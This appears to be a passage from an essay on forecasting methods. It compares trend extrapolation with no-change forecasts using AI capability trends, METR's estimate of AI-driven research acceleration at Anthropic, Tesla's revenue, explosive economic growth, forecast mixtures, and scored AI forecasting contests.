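Recent jumps in AI look small by AI Impacts' measure. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was worth about nine months of progress at METR's original pace and took two and a half months, so the new model was about six months ahead of schedule. A jump worth ten years at that pace would need 17 doublings, which would take the horizon from 5 hours to more than 350 years of full-time work. When the existing trend is this fast, a forecast can be badly wrong even if no jump is large by AI Impacts' measure.

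Even smaller jumps are hard to time. ryan_greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than usual but without very large jumps.

### When the rate of growth changes

On a logarithmic scale, an acceleration appears as an upward bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for one in four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, checked the curves' predictions against later results, then added more data and repeated the test. This is a harder test than Ge and colleagues', because a flexible curve can't do well just by matching the points it was fitted to. However, none of the eight curves had a ceiling.

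Three of the measures had accelerated: Epoch's index, METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and developers hadn't been training them for such conditions.

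Several steadily steepening curves predicted the later results about as well as the two straight lines, but their forecasts are very different. The two lines imply that AI will keep improving at its new, faster pace, while a hyperbola, one of the eight candidates, reaches infinity on a particular date. A coming explosion can be as hard to see in early data as a coming plateau, and again the forecaster needs to know what is causing the change.

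If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it might be temporary. *metr time horizons now 10x year* argued that developers had been increasing the computing power for reinforcement learning, the training method behind these models, much faster than their total computing power. They could do that only until reinforcement learning took up a large part of the total, probably within about a year, so the post forecast a slowdown. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 would still leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. One commenter thought the slowdown was already visible in the 80% horizons, which seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3.

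### How AI research by AI could steepen the trend

AI systems that help with AI research could make acceleration last, because better AI would speed up the research that produces still better AI. People often call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but two economists writing for METR (2026) warned in a July note that the term has conflicting definitions. Some people use it for any such feedback, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

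Suppose an ability takes six months to double, and each further doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first ten doublings then take 39 months, instead of the 60 they would take at a constant rate. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take only 6/0.1 = 60 months, which is impossible, so something must eventually slow the process. The first three doublings take 6, 5.4 and 4.9 months, and differences this small are easy to mistake for noise.

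Forethought, a research organisation, examined two limits that might slow AI progress. A fixed supply of computing power restricts how many experiments researchers can run at once, and each new generation of AI may take months to train. But better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. METR's economists add that researchers might run short of data, or that AI might become good at research without improving as much at other work. The economists found none of these reasons for a slowdown overwhelming, and were least certain about how better AI affects algorithmic progress.

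AI has to speed up researchers by much more than it speeds up overall progress because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress depends on both training compute and algorithms. If each normally contributes one unit a year, total progress is two units. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as normal.

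Discovering better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery depends on the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gets a range of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easier ones, so her best guess for the present is about ten times. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

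Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly 12-fold gain from its internal models. That agrees with Cotra's guess, but people can overestimate how much a tool helps them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The same calculation would give a very different gain if overall progress has risen by much less than a factor of two, or if experiments matter more than labour.

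### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, it was unclear whether any of this was happening. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used data from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it wouldn't surprise them if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

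The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested two possible reasons for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

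Small differences in this estimate have large consequences. If the logarithm of the time horizon still rises in step with the Epoch index, and the horizon was doubling every four months before the speed-up, a year of progress looks like this:

| Speed-up | Doubling time | Growth of the horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8-fold |
| 1.1 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| 1.4 | 2.9 months | 18-fold |
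| 1.9 | 2.1 months | 52-fold |
| 2.9 | 1.4 months | 416-fold |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, which weakens the explanation Todd suggested for Mythos. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

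Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors. The redacted evidence may well strengthen the case, but METR also says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that interpretation much harder to defend. A forecaster who uses only public releases may therefore notice a change of pace months late.

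METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, defined as progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. The company told prospective investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic already has.

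### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about what METR's figures imply if AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9. They then forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which they define as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI.

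Their date depended on what they extrapolated:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's existing model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to work on | July or September 2027 |
| The growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
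| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All of the group's forecasters now expect the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

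The dates fall within about sixteen months of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data. An error in the company's index or in its staff's reports would affect several of them at once. Some of the methods also leave out the further speed-up that better AI would bring, which could make their dates too late.

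The earliest date has a different problem. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Keeping only the simulated futures with that speed-up by then leaves a small set in which AI progress is unusually fast. This is reasonable if the model was right and something unlikely happened, but the surprise also suggests that the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later.

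The revision also depends on which value in METR's range is correct. At the low end, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and if AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, it speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, so in that case the acceleration was roughly what he had forecast.

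## Resolving conflicts between the two forecasts

A trend can look plausible on its own and still be impossible if everything around it stays the same. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* gives two examples. In early 2020, the trend in Covid cases contradicted the assumption that there would be no lockdowns. Tesla's growth contradicted the assumption that the US economy would continue as normal. The trend turned out to be the better forecast for Covid, while Steinhardt guessed that assuming constancy would be closer to the truth for Tesla. He leaves students to work out how to tell such cases apart.

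### Tesla and the US economy

Tesla's *TSLA Q4 2022 Update* gives revenue of $31.5 billion for 2020. Fifteen more years of 50% growth would bring it to

31.5 × 1.5^15 ≈ 13,800 billion dollars, or $13.8 trillion.

Tesla's $13.8 trillion is about 65% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces) in 2020. But the economy grows too. Spending on data centres is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP (Furman 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*), so GDP is now roughly $34 trillion. If it grows by 4% a year, including inflation, it will reach about $48 trillion in 2035, and Tesla's figure would be 29% of that.

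Revenue also isn't directly comparable with GDP, which counts only value added (a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies). For 2025, Tesla (2025) reports revenue of $94.8 billion and $77.7 billion in costs of producing what it sold. Those costs include parts from suppliers, but also the wages of Tesla's own workers, which count as value added. If value added is 30% of revenue, Tesla would make up about 9% of GDP in 2035, even if it did all its work in the United States.

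These two corrections cut Tesla's share from 65% to 9%, but they delay the date when Tesla passes half of the economy by only about six years, from 2034 to about 2040. At 50% growth a year, even a large error in the starting level shifts that date only slightly.

The size of the car market would have stopped the trend sooner. Figures in Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026) imply that Tesla earns about $42,000 in automotive revenue per car delivered. At that price, Tesla would have to sell 327 million cars a year to bring in $13.8 trillion, but the world buys about 90 million. The trend would require Tesla to sell all 90 million by about 2032.

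Growth actually ended much earlier:

| Year | Revenue at 50% growth from 2020 | Actual revenue | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $47 billion | $54 billion | 71% |
| 2022 | $71 billion | $81 billion | 51% |
| 2023 | $106 billion | $97 billion | 19% |
| 2024 | $160 billion | $98 billion | 1% |
| 2025 | $239 billion | $95 billion | −3% |

In 2025, Tesla's annual revenue fell for the first time, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s First Ever Annual Revenue Drop Is Not The Concerning Part* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $28.05 billion, 0.2% less than a year earlier.

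Steinhardt was right that the size of the economy would limit Tesla's growth, but that was no reason to expect Tesla's revenue to stay the same. The 50% trend was within 13% of the actual figure through 2023. By 2025 it was 2.5 times the actual figure, while a no-change forecast from 2020 was a third of it. The trend's absurd result for 2035 was weak evidence against using it for the first three years.

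A shorter trend window would have given a very different forecast. Revenue grew by only 21% a year from 2018 to 2020, and extending that pace gives $82 billion for 2025, which is 13% too low. But it also gives $46 billion for 2022, when actual revenue was $81 billion. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Tesla had been promising 50% annual growth since early 2021. Such a promise is better evidence of how many cars a company plans to build than of how many it will sell.

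### Tests for choosing between them

It helps to ask which quantity drives the other. Rising Covid cases filled hospitals, and governments responded with lockdowns, so a forecaster who accepted the trend in cases had no good reason to expect the number of lockdowns to stay at zero. The economy affects Tesla more than Tesla affects the economy, because customers' incomes limit how much Tesla can sell, and Tesla is too small to change how fast the economy grows. So a trend in a cause is a good reason to expect its effects to change, but a trend in something small usually can't continue past whatever limits it.

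The length and steadiness of each record also matter. Tesla's growth was five years old and uneven. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. But a long record is useful only while its causes stay the same. Most countries had gone decades without a lockdown, yet a trend only weeks old was the better guide.

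A forecaster can also list what would have to happen for each forecast to come true. For Tesla's trend to last until 2035, people would have to buy more than three times as many cars as they do now, all of them from Tesla, or Tesla would need a new business much larger than its present one. For lockdowns to stay at zero, the epidemic would have had to slow down by itself, or governments would have had to accept overwhelmed hospitals. In both cases, these requirements were much harder to believe than those of the competing forecast.

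The two forecasts may not conflict until far in the future. Tesla's revenue at 50% growth would have been $106 billion in 2023, well under 1% of GDP, so a forecaster could have accepted both the trend and a normal economy for that year. For Covid, the conflict was only weeks away. The forecaster should work out when the forecasts become incompatible and use both until then. The rule that compares a trend with σ/√m can't identify that date, because it tests whether a single series has a trend.

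When these tests disagree, the direction of cause and effect should usually count most. It gives the right answer for both Covid and Tesla, while the length of the record gives the wrong answer for Covid.

### Economic growth under AI

Extrapolating AI revenue growth now conflicts with forecasting a normal economy, much as extrapolating Tesla's growth did, but the conflict would come sooner. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined revenue of $100 billion a year, about 0.3% of US GDP. If their revenue kept growing 4.75-fold a year, the industry's pace in 2025, it would equal all of today's US GDP in early 2030. Either their growth will slow sharply within four years, or the economy will become very different.

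Tesla's example suggests that AI revenue growth will slow. But some researchers take seriously the possibility that it won't, because the history of economic growth can support either forecast.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, compares the two versions of that history. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. But over the last 10,000 years, the growth rate of world output has increased. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%, which Davidson calls explosive growth. The world economy would then double every 2.6 years.

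Roodman fitted a model to the longer record. In its simplest form, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, y:

growth rate = s × y^B.

If B is zero, growth is steady. Roodman estimates that B is 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Each doubling then takes about two-thirds as long as the last, and output becomes infinite on a particular date. His median estimate of that date is 2047.

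A rough calculation shows that Roodman's projection fits recent growth poorly. In the simple formula, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(B × current growth rate). For 28 years to remain in 2019, the world economy would have needed to be growing by 6.5% a year. It had grown by 3.6% a year since 2000, doubling in size, and starting from that rate moves the date from 2047 to 2069. The calculation is only approximate because Roodman's full model also includes random shocks and depreciation.

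An older forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, but the population is now growing by only about 1% a year. Roodman takes his own result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, not as a prediction of infinite output. He thinks the economy might either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

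### Why growth sped up and then steadied

Davidson's explanation for both records starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. Twice as many workers with twice as many factories can make about twice as much, using the same technology. If the technology also improves, output more than doubles. For most of history, more output also meant more food and therefore more people, who had more ideas, and this feedback made growth accelerate.

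Around 1880, families in the richest countries began having fewer children as they became wealthier. More output no longer produced more people, so the feedback stopped and growth steadied. Sufficiently capable AI could restart the feedback, because an economy can use extra output to build more AI systems, which can produce more ideas. That requires AI to replace people very effectively in both research and ordinary production.

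Some evidence supports this account. Davidson cites a comparison of five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But five regions are a small sample, and estimates of ancient output are very uncertain. Growth may also have jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, instead of accelerating throughout history. Roodman's model does not explain well how fast growth rose at that time.

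Steady growth is hard to explain. In most economic models, it requires some quantity to have exactly the right value, and a slight change makes growth speed up or fade away. Davidson thinks the most likely explanation is that the number of researchers grew fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. If so, economic growth would slow as population growth slows. So even without AI, this explanation doesn't support another century of 2% growth.

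### The case for steady growth

The best argument for forecasting a constant growth rate is that the record of 2% growth already includes electricity, cars and computers. Each of these grew very quickly for a time, but none permanently changed the growth rate of the richest economies. A forecaster who extended any of their trends to the whole economy would have been wrong.

Forecasters can also expect too little. In 1998, the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Smith (2026) points out in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that information technology was already driving a productivity boom at the time. But the boom was temporary, so Krugman could be wrong about the internet even if the long-run growth rate didn't change.

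Tasks that AI can't do could also hold growth back. Suppose everything the economy produces requires some work that only people can do, and this work takes up 10% of their time. If AI does the rest for free and everyone moves to the remaining tasks, output can rise at most tenfold. A tenfold rise over 20 years is growth of about 12% a year, which would be extraordinary but well below 30%. Output could exceed this limit only if AI learned the remaining tasks or people found ways to do without them.

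Most economists have sided with the forecast of constant growth. In the survey Davidson describes, experts expected world output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and all were at least 90% sure that growth would stay below 5%. However, the survey showed them growth figures only for 1900 to 2000 and didn't mention AI. Growth was steady over that period, so someone who sees only those figures will naturally anchor on them. Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.7% gain over ten years also leaves the growth rate almost unchanged.

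### What AI has done to growth so far

Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that was spent on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US GDP. The building boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Furman stresses that this result comes from just one model.

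A much larger figure was widely quoted a year earlier. Furman had calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of GDP growth. Fortune (2025) reported that he didn't think growth would have stopped without this investment, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other sectors would have grown more. The 92% is therefore the share of growth that occurred in this category, and only the 0.3% is an estimate of how much growth the boom caused.

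Neither figure measures whether AI makes workers more productive, which is what matters for explosive growth. Furman sees signs of a small gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists also find small effects so far, and think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 冯 (2026) reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and that he rejects Silicon Valley's hopes of 10%. Over a decade, those rates would raise output per hour by 16%, 28% and 159%.

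The steady forecast implies small effects, but an explosion would also start small. Suppose AI adds 0.1% to output this year and the total addition doubles every year. After four years it has added 1.6%. Half of that, 0.8 percentage points, came in the latest year, and economists could easily attribute it to something else. After eight years it has added 25.6%, again half of it in the latest year. The present figures are good evidence against an explosion that has already begun, but weak evidence about the 2030s.

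### Applying the tests to growth

The direction of cause and effect doesn't settle this case, because it could run both ways. AI could speed up the economy, just as Covid cases drove lockdowns, but the economy also pays for AI, just as it limited Tesla. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. That is more than the present 2.5% and larger than past booms in railways or highways, but the economy could afford it. But spending can't keep growing much faster than GDP indefinitely unless AI makes GDP grow faster too.

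The length of the record doesn't settle the conflict between the forecasts either. Steady growth has lasted about two centuries and is much better documented. The acceleration in growth goes back much further, but it stopped in the richest countries when its apparent cause disappeared. The trend in AI abilities is less than ten years old, and those abilities have to spread through workplaces before they affect output.

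It is more informative to compare what each forecast requires. For growth to stay near 2% until 2100, AI must never become a good substitute for people across research and production, or some other bottleneck must hold output back for decades. For growth to reach 30%, AI would have to do nearly all important work, including physical work, and companies would have to build machines and power supplies faster than ever before. Neither set of conditions is easy to dismiss, but the second would be much harder to meet in five years than in fifty.

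Davidson reaches a similar conclusion about timing, giving more weight to steady growth in the near future and to acceleration over longer periods. A forecast close to normal growth is hard to beat for next year. Davidson considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible in the second half of the century, and a forecaster who predicts only 2% growth for that period is ignoring much of the evidence.

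### The case for conservative forecasts

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, argue that forecasters should be conservative, meaning consistent with everything known about the past and present. They give 28 guidelines for doing this and report that following a single guideline reduced errors by 28% on average. They illustrate the rule with a 1980 bet between the economist Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich chose five metals whose prices had been rising and bet that the prices would be higher in ten years. Simon's forecast of no increase after inflation was more accurate for all five.

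They recommend extending a trend cautiously in four situations. The evidence varies a lot, and so does its relevance to AI's time horizon:

| Reason for caution | Evidence | Does it apply to the time horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| The series is unstable | 10 comparisons, errors 5% smaller | Not much, since growth has been fairly steady since 2019 |
| The trend conflicts with known causes | 10 comparisons, errors 30% smaller | No, while developers keep increasing their investment |
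| The forecast looks further ahead than the record looks back | 1 comparison, errors 43% smaller | Yes, for forecasts beyond about 2033 |
| Short-term and long-term trends point in different directions | None | No, both point upwards |

The 43% comes from a study of new medicines that used average sales trends for similar products. The study supports borrowing information from other cases, but it doesn't directly test damping.

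Armstrong and colleagues say that all 150 experimental comparisons they found supported the guidelines, but they also describe a study in which one of the recommended methods made forecasts less accurate. They concede that a no-change forecast isn't always conservative. For example, a shop that cuts the price of its baked beans should expect to sell more. Damping can also be wrong, either after a sharp change in causes or when a long trend has well-understood causes that are likely to continue. Their example is Moore's law, under which computer performance doubled about every two years for half a century.

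The rule is therefore only as good as the forecaster's judgment about which knowledge matters. Armstrong and colleagues criticised official forecasts of global warming for breaking 72 of 89 forecasting principles, but the world has continued to warm, for physical reasons that scientists understood well at the time. One forecaster can call it conservative to assume that economic growth will stay at 2%, and another can call it conservative to assume that a steady trend in AI will continue. The rule supports both assumptions for the next year or two, but it doesn't determine which to favour once they conflict.

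### Combining the forecasts

A forecaster who can't choose between the two forecasts can combine them. CeSIA gives an example in which recent history suggests 3 to 4 years between major AI breakthroughs, and a trend in computing power suggests 1.5 to 2. It recommends a mixture model and says the combined forecast might be 2 to 3 years, with more uncertainty. But that range falls between the two original forecasts, where neither puts its estimate.

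A mixture adds the probabilities, not the dates. If the trend forecast gives probability p₁(t) to a time t and the forecast from history gives p₀(t), the mixture is

p(t) = w × p₁(t) + (1 − w) × p₀(t),

where w is the weight on the trend. CeSIA doesn't say how likely each range is to be right, so suppose that each follows a bell curve with an 80% chance of containing the answer and a 10% chance on either side. The mixture then has two peaks, at about 1.75 and 3.5 years. With equal weights, the earlier peak is twice as high because its range is half as wide.

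Between 2 and 3 years there is a valley. The trend forecast gives a 10% chance to times later than 2 years, and the forecast from history gives a 10% chance to times earlier than 3. The mixture therefore gives the valley a 10% chance whatever the weights:

| Weight on the trend | Less than 2 years | 2 to 3 years | More than 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 45% | 10% | 45% |
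| 70% | 63% | 10% | 27% |

Averaging the two central estimates gives 2.6 years, which is very unlikely under both forecasts. The median of the mixture isn't much more useful, because it jumps across the low-probability gap between the two forecasts when the weights change. Lowering the weight on the trend from 60% to 40% moves the median from 1.9 years to 3.1.

The mixture is also easy to update. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights and two years pass without a breakthrough. The chance of this was 10% if the trend forecast was right and nearly 100% if the other was, so the weight on the trend falls to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. The forecast is now clearly 3 to 4 years from the original starting date. A forecaster who had kept only the average of 2.6 years could not make this correction.

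Averaging is still useful when the truth can easily lie between the two forecasts. For Tesla's revenue in 2025, the 50% growth trend gave $239 billion and no change gave $31.5 billion. Their average on a logarithmic scale is $87 billion, 8% below the actual figure. Growth can slow gradually, so an intermediate result was quite plausible. An intermediate result could also be plausible for AI breakthroughs if growth in computing power slowed partway. The forecaster should then add that partial slowdown to the mixture as a third forecast with its own weight.

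Armstrong and colleagues found that across 11 studies, averaging forecasts from different methods gave errors 11.5% smaller on average than those of the individual forecasts. Reviews of hundreds of papers suggest that equal weights are often best. These findings support averaging forecasts whose errors tend to cancel out. A forecaster with strong evidence that one method is better should give it more weight and choose the weights before seeing the results.

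Averaging two forecasts of economic growth can hide how much they disagree. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to growth of 2% a year over a decade and a 20% chance to growth of 30% a year. The average rate is 7.6%, which would roughly double the economy by the end of the decade. But the economy would grow by only 22% in total at the lower rate, and would become almost 14 times as large at the higher one. A government that planned its pensions or power grid for a doubling would be badly prepared for either outcome.

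## Checking forecasts of AI against what happened

A forecaster who combines a trend with a forecast of no change must decide how much weight to give each, and the best guide is how well such forecasts have done before. For AI, that record now includes several contests and surveys, and a detailed scenario whose authors graded it themselves.

### Scoring against no change and a constant rate

An error means little on its own. Missing a benchmark score by ten points is bad if the score moved by two points and good if it moved by fifty. It helps to compare the forecast with two simple baselines, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the recent rate will continue. The skill of a forecast against a baseline is

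skill = 1 − (error of the forecast)/(error of the baseline).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast as good as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a forecast worse than the baseline has a negative skill.

In a survey about 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. The median answer was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that many respondents who explained their answers had assumed that revenue would double or triple. Starting from the true figure of $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, the forecasts compare as follows:

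| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Amount | Outcome divided by forecast | Error (natural logarithm of the ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $6.4 billion | 4.8 | 1.56 |
| Twofold growth | $12.8 billion | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| Survey median | $16 billion | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| Threefold growth | $19.2 billion | 1.6 | 0.46 |

The survey median has a skill of 0.59 against a baseline of no change, 0.26 against twofold growth and −0.40 against threefold growth. Someone who chooses the baseline's growth rate after seeing the outcome can therefore make the same forecast look good or bad.

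The respondents also had a misleading anchor. The survey listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Going from $4.7 billion to $16 billion requires 3.4-fold growth, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $22 billion. If respondents took $4.7 billion as the year-end figure, the old number and the underestimate of growth each account for about half of the error.

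A more careful extrapolation might not have helped. Revenue had risen from $4.7 billion to $6.4 billion in about four months, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace it would have reached $16 billion. The respondents gave the same figure, probably by coincidence. The remaining error came from growth speeding up to almost fivefold a year, which neither baseline allows for.

Questions with a yes-or-no answer need a different measure. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is

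(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3 = 0.26.

A confident forecast of no change would have scored 1, the worst possible result. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the median respondent, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four tests over the next four years. These were the first results:

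| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best scores in 2021 had been 6.9% on MATH and, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog on the future of AI, 44% on MMLU. The forecasts' errors, in percentage points, were only 13% smaller on MATH and 56% smaller on MMLU than those of a forecast of no change (skill scores of 0.13 and 0.56). Progress on the image robustness test was slower than expected.

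The forecasters' errors may be partly explained by the small prizes, which averaged about $20 per question for each participant, and by Hypermind's interface, which sometimes prevented them from entering a wide enough range. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without these limits. The 2022 score on MATH was already near the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

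The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline and raised the record from about 7% to 50%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the no-change forecast would have been almost perfect and Hypermind's forecast would have been too high. One reading from a series that jumps like this is a poor test of a forecasting method.

A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported best scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts in July 2022, and the results fell at their 41st and 66th percentiles. The combined forecast from users of Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, mainly because their MMLU forecast was too low. Their median at the time of Steinhardt's forecast was 72.5%, although he estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.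 One participant suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had pulled down less informed forecasters' estimates, as the old revenue figure may have done in the AI Digest survey.

Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so readers could check them as well as the final number. For MATH, he had listed improvements such as better training data and better prompts, and thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine. By his count, the actual gain was 18. He had identified most of the causes but forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

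### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered AI and other threats to humanity, ran for four months in 2022 and closed to forecasts a month before ChatGPT was released. According to Hadshar (2023), *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments). They made forecasts, then revised them in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

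Three years later, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI progress that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
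| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models contributed to all four outcomes, so the outcomes were related. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a one in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a one in 500 chance. If they were so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the rest, the chances would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic about AI, but the four outcomes are much weaker evidence of this than they would be if they were independent.

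The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. People who expect moderate progress in every field will underestimate it in fast-moving fields and overestimate it in slow ones.

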